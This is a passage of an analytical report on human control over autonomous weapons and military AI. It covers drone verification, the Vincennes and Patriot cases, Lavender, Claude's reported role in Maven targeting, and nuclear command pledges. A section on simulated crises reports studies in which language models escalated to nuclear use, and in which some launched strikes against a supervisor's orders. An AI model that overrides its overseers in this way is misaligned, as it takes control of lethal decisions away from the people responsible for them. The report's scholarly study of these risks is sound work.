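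Partial autonomy complicates checking a line more than describing it. A human approves the attack in a permitted mission but not in a forbidden one, and most soldiers could explain that difference. Before armies accepted drones that continue a mission without a link to an operator, an inspector could have looked for a camera connected to an onboard processor able to guide an attack, but permitted drones now carry those parts too.

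### What logs, tests, inspections and incident reports could show

The December draft relied on states to check themselves, through legal reviews, testing and internal investigations. It encouraged them to exchange information about their legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

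Logs could distinguish the two missions by recording whether the operator or the recognition program supplied the first image. The drone usually destroys its log when it explodes, and jamming may prevent it from sending a copy, but the control station would still have the launch order, with either a marked tank or a square on a map. A government could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters them. It could then open the records after a disputed strike. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not false entries or launches that nobody recorded. A log may also show a genuine approval based on false information. A Lieber Institute series on cyber attacks warns that operators can make the right decision on corrupted information.

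Test records would show whether developers had tested a search mode, which they would probably do before fielding one. The records are less useful for predicting how the weapon will behave in battle. If a drone makes no wrong identification in 300 independent trials, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate in similar conditions is below about 1 per cent. An army that launched 5,000 such drones could still hit around 50 wrong targets. Smoke, camouflage or an unfamiliar model of tractor could raise the error rate, and a later software update would make the old record a poor guide. Realistic testing, which the December draft recommended, is well worth doing for safety, but it cannot show which mode an army used on a given day.

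Inspections would carry the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe, and an army could still install the search program after the inspectors left. States could make inspection easier by banning any onboard processor able to recognise targets. Inspectors could then check a random sample of drones without reading their code, and captured drones would reveal violations. But the ban would also prevent drones from continuing to a marked tank, which is the function armies facing heavy jamming most want to keep.

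Incident reports would mainly reveal mistakes. If a drone searches on its own and destroys a real tank, nobody outside the army that launched it has much reason to investigate. A state could rely on a forbidden search mode for months before a strike on a bus or an ambulance attracted attention. Even then, the December draft required only internal investigations, and on 3 September the chair shortened another provision so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. Unless journalists or UN investigators recovered a memory chip from the wreckage, they would have to ask the army that launched the drone whether a person had chosen the target.

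## What happened to human control in weapons that were accepted

Armies rarely disclose who or what chose a particular target, so researchers studying whether the human role has shrunk rely mainly on brochures, press reports and accident inquiries. Bode's theory predicts that this role will decline gradually. The record supports that prediction for some weapons, particularly the Patriot, but the decline has not been steady. Most makers of loitering munitions have given operators a larger role than the Harpy's crew had, at least on paper.

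### What Bode and Watts counted

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. The catalogue covers short-range guns and missiles such as Phalanx, longer-range systems such as Patriot, and systems that intercept ballistic missiles. Its sources are manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' press releases, think-tank reports, news stories and existing databases.

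Where they could find figures, Bode and Watts recorded how quickly each system in automatic mode can engage a target after detecting it, and how many targets it can track and engage at once. They used these as rough indicators of human control, since nobody can deliberate in a few seconds or follow dozens of targets. Several short-range systems, including the French Crotale, the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets simultaneously. Bode and Watts concluded that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, leaving them with few but extremely difficult tasks.

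These figures show how little an operator can do in automatic mode, but they don't show a decline over time. Phalanx could already fire automatically when it entered service in 1980, so its crews lost most of their role then, not during the decades in which navies got used to it. Later upgrades had mixed effects on human control. One helped the Goalkeeper detect targets and switch between them faster, which leaves its crew less time. Another gave the Crotale an infrared camera, which lets the operator see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

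The rules on when crews may use automatic mode are also mostly secret. A navy could own a gun with a six-second response and almost never let it fire by itself. Bode and Watts acknowledge this and describe their entries as indicative rather than definite.

Two years later, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) did the same for 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. All 24 appeared to have some ability to navigate by themselves, and at least eight seemed to have software that recognises targets. But most manufacturers said that an operator must approve each strike, and most of the munitions reportedly let the operator call off an attack.

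The Harpy of the 1990s needs no human approval to attack, which is evidence against a simple decline in human control. Later designers added a video link and an abort function, which they would have had less reason to do if the Harpy had set the standard. They may have added them because a radar's signal identifies it fairly well, whereas it is easy to confuse a military lorry with a civilian one on camera. Whatever the reason, armies accepted a weapon that needed no human approval and then bought many that did.

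The targets changed more clearly than the operator's role. According to Bode and Watts's summary in *Loitering munitions* (2023), the earliest loitering munitions attacked radars, but 14 of the 24 in the catalogue have target profiles for attacking people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. Current anti-personnel models can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours. A mistaken approval is therefore more likely to kill a civilian than when these weapons attacked only radars.

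Bode and Watts also worry about capabilities that armies have not yet used. Wahid Nawabi, whose company makes the American Switchblade munition, said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Bode and Watts accept that direct human control over individual strikes is a widely held principle, but they are concerned that an army under pressure could abandon it without buying a new weapon.

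### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

One of the deadliest failures in the air-defence study happened after a person had approved the attack. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and ships and directs weapons against them. American captains had more freedom to shoot than a year earlier, because an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in May 1987 and killed 37 sailors.

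The airliner appeared on the Vincennes's radar at 10:47. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter heading straight for the ship at about 450 knots. They sent warnings on military and civilian channels and treated its silence as a sign of hostility, although the pilot was probably not listening to those channels. Crew members also told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, but the Aegis display correctly showed it climbing.

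Bode and Watts trace this mistake partly to a change of track number. Aegis had first called the airliner track 4474, then automatically renumbered it 4131 and gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have found an aircraft that was descending. Nobody senior checked the altitude again. Rogers decided to fire at 10:51, four minutes after the airliner appeared, and all 290 people on board died.

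The Pentagon's investigators found that Aegis had performed as designed. It could not identify types of aircraft, which was left to human judgment. They blamed the shortage of time and believed stress had probably contributed significantly. Bode and Watts attribute the disaster mainly to the difficulty of working with such a complex system, which this crew had never used in combat.

A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had no Aegis system but shared tactical data with the Vincennes. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter, and his specialists identified its civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. This suggests that better interpretation could have saved the airliner. It doesn't show that Aegis caused the error, because the Vincennes, unlike the Sides, was in the middle of a gun battle.

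The navy responded to the disaster with a seven-year research project and changed the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error. This improved human control but left the captain's authority largely unchanged. For treaty drafters, the case shows the risk of relying on human approval alone. Rogers personally authorised the attack and had far more than the ten seconds that some operators get, but he acted on false information.

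### The Patriot attacks of 2003

In the Patriot attacks, the software itself was wrong. A Patriot battery's computer classifies an object as an aircraft or a type of missile from its flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode, the crew then decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, once the crew has made the battery ready, it can fire without further human action.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The crew electronically queried the aircraft to check whether it was friendly, but received no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, the Patriot crew in the second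 case saw what looked like a ballistic missile and made the launchers ready, and the battery then fired because it was in automatic mode. These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign.

The British inquiry into the Tornado found several causes. Engineers had based the classification rules on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The battery was working apart from the wider air-defence network, and both the identification procedures and the Tornado's own equipment had problems. The battery's crew had learned to react quickly and "trust the Patriot system". The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about training. It was also puzzled that the army had never properly fixed the identification system, which had performed poorly in many exercises.

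The army's behaviour before the war is the best evidence for Bode's account in any of these cases. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used the Patriot in automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to official statistics, it destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, although a congressional report later put the overall figure below 9 per cent. The army became so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced its crews' training and experience. According to Scharre, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado.

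The human role shrank in a weapon already in service, and apparent success helped make this seem reasonable. A procedure suited to heavy missile attacks also shaped how crews dealt with aircraft. But according to the British account, the crew in the Tornado case still decided whether to fire. They lacked the knowledge to question the computer's output.

The armed forces then tightened control by requiring Patriot crews to get specific permission from the air force's controlling authority before firing. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for many years, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives too soon for a crew to wait. Training became slightly longer but otherwise changed little. The tighter rules count against the idea that accepted practice can only lower the standard, though the army mainly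 added another person who could refuse permission and did much less to help crews understand the system.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The dispute over loitering munitions is more basic, because outsiders often cannot confirm whether an autonomous attack took place. The best-known claim comes from a UN report, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). It concerned fighting near Tripoli in March 2020, when forces allied with the UN-backed government drove back those of General Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and convoys.

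The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that weighs about seven kilograms and can fly for half an hour. The panel added that these weapons had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". This describes what the weapons could do, but as Bode and Watts point out, the panel did not state explicitly that a Kargu-2 had operated in autonomous mode or killed anyone. The word "or" also leaves open whether remotely piloted drones carried out the attacks.

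Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that remnants of a Kargu-2 drone were found in Libya. The remnants show that someone brought the weapon there, but not who chose its targets. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could attack autonomously. STM's chief executive said it could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button".

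In 2018 STM advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes", and its promotional video showed the drone apparently detecting a parked pick-up truck before striking it. After the UN report, the company dropped the word "autonomous" from its description and stressed that an operator performs the strike. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language rather than its technology.

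This is weak evidence about the attack but fairly good evidence about the norm, because a company that thought customers and governments were indifferent to human control would have had little reason to revise its brochures. The change is also a reason to distrust manufacturers' claims about autonomy, since they may exaggerate it to sell a weapon and play it down when critics pay attention. Horowitz has observed that the "autonomy" they advertise often means only that the drone corrects its flight towards a target a person has identified.

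### What drones in Ukraine do for themselves

In Ukraine, the most common and best-documented form of autonomy is terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone to a target the pilot has marked. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law has sold a module that takes over for roughly the last 500 metres. The pilot still chooses the target, but if the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

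The military benefit appears to be large. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attack drones from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A unit would then need, on average, fewer than two drones for each successful attack instead of five to ten. Results will vary with jamming, weather and the pilot's skill, but even half this improvement would give an army a strong reason to buy the software.

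Target recognition with approval goes further. The software marks likely vehicles on the screen, and the operator decides which of them to attack. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions in their 2023 catalogue, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. Video from such a drone may show a box around a tank, but it cannot show whether the operator or the software noticed the tank first, or how carefully the operator looked before approving the strike.

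Claims that drones select targets without approval are much harder to verify, and they usually come from interested parties. In October 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker, which was selling the Scout drone, told *New Scientist* that the drone had attacked targets without approval on a small scale. No independent investigator has publicly confirmed the strikes.

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency similarly claimed that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. It published details of components from recovered drones, including a powerful Nvidia computing module. The agency has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The module makes the claim more credible because it could run recognition software, but it could also support navigation or terminal guidance.

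Stop Killer Robots reports autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and the Lieber Institute's contributor has given up on requiring human approval. Both may be right about the direction of the war, but neither establishes how often drones choose targets without a person. Terminal guidance seems to be in wide use, and some attacks without approval have probably happened, though their number is unknown.

### Do operators question the machine?

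Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person will sometimes disagree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The Patriot crews of 2003 seem to have shown this bias, but the crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake by overlooking a correct display. Accidents are a poor guide to how common either error is, because nobody investigates the many occasions when operators make the right decision.

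Experiments can measure this more directly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as either more or less competent, and could change their answer. People rely on the adviser too much if they switch when it is wrong, and too little if they ignore good advice.

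The results depended on how much participants knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and how the adviser was described also mattered. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course that teaches them to trust a system could make them worse supervisors than a longer one that also teaches them how it fails.

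Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) used a harsher test in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission decided whether briefly displayed targets were enemies or civilians, and then whether to kill them. A robot advised them, but disagreed with them at random. Participants still reversed their decisions in most cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

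Suppose an operator is right 70 per cent of the time but reverses 60 per cent of the answers that a random adviser disputes. The operator then ends up right on only 46 per cent of the disputed targets (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), slightly worse than tossing a coin. The operator and adviser together are less accurate than the operator alone, although the record shows human approval for every strike.

Neither study tested trained crews in combat. Participants faced no danger, had not spent months learning a particular system's strengths and faults, and would not have to answer for a real death. Trained crews might resist bad advice better, or fatigue and orders to act quickly might make them defer more. The experiments show that approval can easily become a formality, but not how often this happens in a Ukrainian drone unit or on an American ship.

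Organisations can also reduce or worsen the bias. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita (2024) compared the army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis and argued that the two services relied on automation to different degrees because their doctrine and training differed. Both systems have to deal with fast missiles, so if doctrine and training can change how crews use them, speed does not completely determine the human role. This is encouraging for Bode's practical proposals.

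### Separating acceptance from other pressures

Jamming is the most obvious rival explanation for what has happened in Ukraine, because a pilot cannot approve a target he can no longer see, whatever his army regards as normal. A lost connection can remove a safeguard even without an autonomous drone, as it did when Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020. According to an Iranian commander, the air-defence operator sought permission to fire but could not reach his superiors, because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. He had about ten seconds to decide and fired without permission, killing 176 people.

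Both sides in Ukraine have also responded to jamming by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. The cable carries video and commands, so the pilot stays in control, and radio jamming cannot affect it. It also adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, yet both armies have used these drones in large numbers. That choice would be harder to explain if they had stopped caring about human control. But they may just think that a pilot hits more targets than software does, in which case they could drop the pilot when the software improves.

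Labour shortages, like jamming, give armies a reason to automate. In September 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* described Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate small groups of drones. A mission that would normally have needed nine people needed three, although a person still authorised the attack. An army short of pilots would want this software even if nobody had accepted Phalanx or the Harpy. Each approval is likely to get less attention when fewer people are watching more drones.

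The need to react quickly explains much of the automation in air defence, but it doesn't explain why the US Army gave its Patriot crews less training between 1991 and 2003. The army might have been able to keep more experienced crews without slowing the system down. Confidence in the automatic mode is a better explanation, though the army may also have wanted to save money or personnel. Because this change happened within one weapon, it doesn't show that accepting the Patriot led anyone to accept an autonomous drone.

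Researchers could test Bode's account better by looking at units with working radio links, enough pilots and time to examine each target. If those units also let drones select targets without human approval, jamming, labour shortages and speed could not explain their decision. If they kept human approval and only heavily jammed units gave it up, reliable radio links might do more to preserve human control than another declaration in Geneva.

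## Whether delegation spreads from weapons to targeting and nuclear decisions

Some critics of autonomous weapons worry less about a drone that chooses which tank to attack than about what armies may let machines decide next. Strategic delegation means letting machines make decisions about the course of a war, such as which targets a campaign should attack, when to escalate, or whether to use nuclear weapons. These critics claim that a state becomes more likely to delegate these larger decisions once it lets weapons choose targets in single engagements.

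If an army has both autonomous drones and AI planning software, that does little to prove this claim, because the army might have bought the software even without the drones. The same is true of naval guns and loitering munitions.

### Four ways delegation could spread

Faster weapons could force commanders to delegate targeting and nuclear decisions to software by leaving them less time to decide. If drones can find and hit targets within minutes, a headquarters that takes a day to assign targets will delay strikes, and its staff will want software to assign them instead. If time pressure is the cause, armies would delegate first where delay is most dangerous, as in missile defence or retaliation on warning of an attack, and keep people in charge of decisions that can wait. Time pressure could not explain letting software choose opening targets that planners had weeks to select.

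Trust may also carry over from one task to another. An officer who has seen a ship's gun stop missiles may be more willing to trust a program that recommends bombing a bridge, although the gun's record is no evidence that the program's recommendations are sound. If so, good experience with one system should lead officers to accept others sooner, and a bad accident should make them warier of all such systems. The closest example is the US Army's relaxed handling of the Patriot after 1991, but there trust spread from the weapon's handling of missiles to its handling of aircraft, not to a different weapon.

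A third possibility is that delegation spreads because extending it takes little work. A program that recognises vehicles for a drone can also search satellite images for a target list, and once an army has put its sensors and maps on one network, it can easily add another function. Delegation should then reach connected systems early and isolated ones late, whatever officers think of the machines. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to make such connections, the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to organise the information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. That would make it easier to extend AI into nuclear systems, but it does not give AI any part in a launch.

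Finally, governments may delegate because they assume their rivals already have. If so, delegation should increase after intelligence reports or rumours that a rival has delegated, and credible reassurance should slow it down. A state could react this way without owning any autonomous weapons. Its rival's acceptance of such weapons would matter only if seeing them used made the state suspect that the rival had also automated targeting or nuclear decisions.

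### Israel's Lavender system

Beyond single engagements, armies have delegated the most to decision-support systems that recommend targets. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used one called Lavender to generate names for its bombing campaign in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to either one. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people.

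According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let units use its lists widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, and checking the target's sex would have caught very few of them.

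The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because analysts can use a database that ranks people in either a careful review or a hurried one. Outsiders cannot check the scores, the sample or the approval records. The officers' testimony is serious evidence about how some units worked, but it does not establish how many of the 37,000 the army attacked or whether 20 seconds was usual.

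Lavender also doesn't fit well with the idea that delegation spreads from small decisions to large ones. According to the officers, commanders set the score above which someone became a target and decided how many civilian deaths to accept, reportedly up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant. They kept the decisions that shaped the campaign and left the choice of individual targets largely to software and hurried analysts.

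Israel had the Harpy and automated missile defences long before it used AI to find targets, which fits the critics' claim that delegation spreads from weapons to targeting. But the army also had a shortage of targets to solve. Aviv Kochavi, its chief of staff until January 2023, said in an interview that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had raised this to 100 a day. An army with too few targets for its bombs would want such software whether or not it trusted autonomous weapons.

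### Claude and the strikes on Iran

American and Israeli forces began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Anthropic's model Claude to assess intelligence, help identify targets and simulate battles. According to the *Washington Post*, Claude worked inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, targeting software that proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

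Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using advanced AI tools to sift large amounts of data. He said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. His statement is consistent with the newspaper coverage, since no newspaper reported that Claude had launched anything, and probably also with the terms Anthropic had defended in its dispute with the Pentagon.

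Maven combines many programs, including some that recognise objects in images, and the reports do not separate Claude's contribution from that of the others. They also do not show how many targets came from the software rather than from plans that officers had drawn up over years, or how often reviewers rejected a suggestion. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed well over a hundred people. The *New York Times* reported that a preliminary inquiry pointed to outdated intelligence about the site. The reporting did not establish whether AI helped select it, and an old database entry could have misled a human planner just as easily.

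The speed of the campaign is weaker evidence of careless approval than it looks. American forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each review took half an hour, a large headquarters could cover them all with 21 teams working around the clock, and planners had probably examined many of the sites beforehand. Spending half an hour on each of Lavender's 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, compared with about 206 hours at 20 seconds each.

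### How little a formal approval may decide

Even a careful reviewer may have limited influence, because the software selects what the reviewer sees. Suppose a program scores 5,000 sites and shows a commander the best 200. The commander rejects 20 and approves the rest. Nobody examines the other 4,800, which may include the missile launcher that most threatens the commander's troops. The 10 per cent rejection rate therefore overstates how much oversight the commander has.

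The reviewer's information often comes from the same source as the recommendation. If an analyst reads only a summary that uses intercepted calls to identify a building as a command post, the analyst can check whether the summary is coherent but not whether it is true. Refusing also takes more effort than agreeing, since an officer who rejects a target usually has to explain why and find another. These pressures add to the automation bias that experiments have found.

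Armies could test how well their reviewers catch wrong targets. Airports sometimes show security staff fake images of weapons and record how many they miss. A headquarters could likewise add targets it knows to be wrong to its lists during exercises. If reviewers approved most of them, the approval step would be a weak safeguard. The results would be more informative than a general assurance that a human is in the loop, although few armed forces would want to publish them.

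### Perimeter and the promises about nuclear launch

Nuclear command is a harder test for the critics' claim because states have openly declared a limit. The Soviet Union came closest to crossing it. According to the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation, but the country built one that kept people involved. That system, Perimeter, entered service in 1985.

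Soviet leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Its light, radiation and seismic sensors would then monitor the country for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether it could still reach the general staff. If it detected explosions and the general staff did not answer, a small crew in a deep bunker would gain the authority to fire command rockets. These rockets would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles while flying over the country. A Russian general said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

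Perimeter's designers feared that American missiles might kill the Soviet leadership before it could give an order, and familiarity with automated guns had no obvious part in their response. The system may even have given leaders more time, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Automation can also make a threat more believable, because carrying it out no longer depends on a person's nerve. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments in which Schwartz and Horowitz found that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility because they reduce human control. States' reasons for delegating nuclear decisions can therefore be independent of how they treat drones.

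Recent commitments, by contrast, call for human control over nuclear decisions, but they differ in scope. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain have a broader policy, quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), of maintaining human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. "Informing" extends the policy to warnings and advice. The United States joined them in that wording in 2022, but the Assembly attributed it only to France and Britain.

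American law is less firm than either promise. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that a human must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy concerns how the decision is carried out more than the information behind it. A 2023 bill would have denied funding for any autonomous system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not enact it.

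### The votes of 2025 and the conferences of 2026

The General Assembly's First Committee approved its first resolution on AI in nuclear command on 6 November 2025, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained.

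The UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, including any part that uses AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This goes well beyond what Biden and Xi affirmed. A government with no intention of automating a launch could still reject it because it wants AI in its warning systems or dislikes other states setting rules for its arsenal. American diplomats raised a similar objection to outside rules when they opposed a separate resolution on military AI that day. According to Klare, they said it might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier.

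The votes therefore show that nuclear states would not endorse a limit broader than the one on launch decisions, even in a non-binding resolution, but not that they have abandoned the launch limit itself. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious move towards lower risk, held back by rivalry and uneven commitments.

No wider agreement followed in 2026. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, 2026), so it produced no joint commitment on AI. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN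 conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

On the public record, the limit on launch decisions has held. No government has announced that a machine may decide to use nuclear weapons, and the promises became more explicit between 2022 and 2024, while armies were adding autonomy to their drones. This counts somewhat against the critics, but it is a weak test because outsiders cannot inspect the systems and promises are easy to keep when nobody wants to break them. Fully autonomous attacks also remain uncommon. Activists cited in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but had not been widely deployed.

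### How warnings and advice could empty the promise

A president could technically keep the promise and still decide very little. A submarine-launched missile may arrive within about 15 minutes, which leaves a few minutes to decide after officers assess the warning. If software has combined the sensor data, judged it to be an attack and ranked the possible responses, the president may do little more than accept or reject its conclusion.

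An example with invented numbers shows why the warning matters so much. Suppose that during one tense night the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of nights without one. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent, because quiet nights are so much more common than attacks. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also raises the alarm, the probability rises to about 99 per cent. But if one program processes the data from both sensors and makes the same mistake with each, the second alarm adds nothing and the true figure is still 9 per cent. A screen that reports two confirmations would be badly misleading.

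Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, faced a version of this problem in September 1983, when a satellite system reported five American missiles. He judged the alarm false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently fooled the satellites. AI could help an officer in his position by finding such contradictions sooner, but it could also hide them by blending every source into a single score. The French and British wording would at least require human involvement at this stage, while the statement by Biden and Xi would not.

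### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what AI advisers might recommend by letting language models play national leaders. In an influential 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight fictional countries. Their actions ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions remained more common and nuclear strikes were rare. Those models are now several generations old. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer ones and found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not solve the problem.

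Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate version published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. Sometimes a random accident replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told it was an accident.

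At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other reduced its level of violence only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, according to Payne's main account, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action and the accident rule raised it to all-out war, though he writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself.

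GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone buying such software. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won six of eight. A real nuclear warning comes with a deadline, so an army that tested the model only in open-ended scenarios would have mistaken it for a cautious one.

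However, the rules encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made concessions therefore tended to lose territory. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some aggressors were told that their opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of each scenario, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The 95 per cent figure applies only to this game and should not be read as an estimate of how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war.

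Human players can also be aggressive in war games, so it helps to compare the models with people. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis to both language models and national security experts, and the models were significantly more aggressive. These experiments put a model in the leader's place, but the more likely danger is a tired leader reading a model's advice. They are still good evidence that armies should not assume such advice will be restrained.

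### Is there evidence that one causes the other?

None of this evidence shows that accepting autonomous weapons has caused a state to delegate strategic decisions. The simulations do not test this, because every model played the leader from the start. Software took on more of the targeting in Lavender and Maven, but the accounts of both give other reasons for it, mainly the wish to produce targets faster. Perimeter came from fear of a surprise attack.

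The American case suggests that delegation can also spread from planning to weapons. US forces used a language model to help plan a large air campaign without first accepting fully autonomous attacks, while insisting that people approve each strike. If shared data and low cost drive the change, planning software may spread fastest in headquarters, where connections are good and there is no jamming, and reach drones later. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026, which anticipates AI initiating actions under human monitoring, fits this pattern at least as well as it fits a spread from weapons to higher-level decisions.

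The idea that trust carries over is the easiest of the four to test. Researchers could randomly assign officers to use autonomous or piloted drones in a war game, then give them all the same AI advice on escalation. If those who had used autonomous drones followed bad advice more often, the critics would have direct evidence for one link in their argument. Assumptions about rivals are much harder to study because intelligence assessments are secret.

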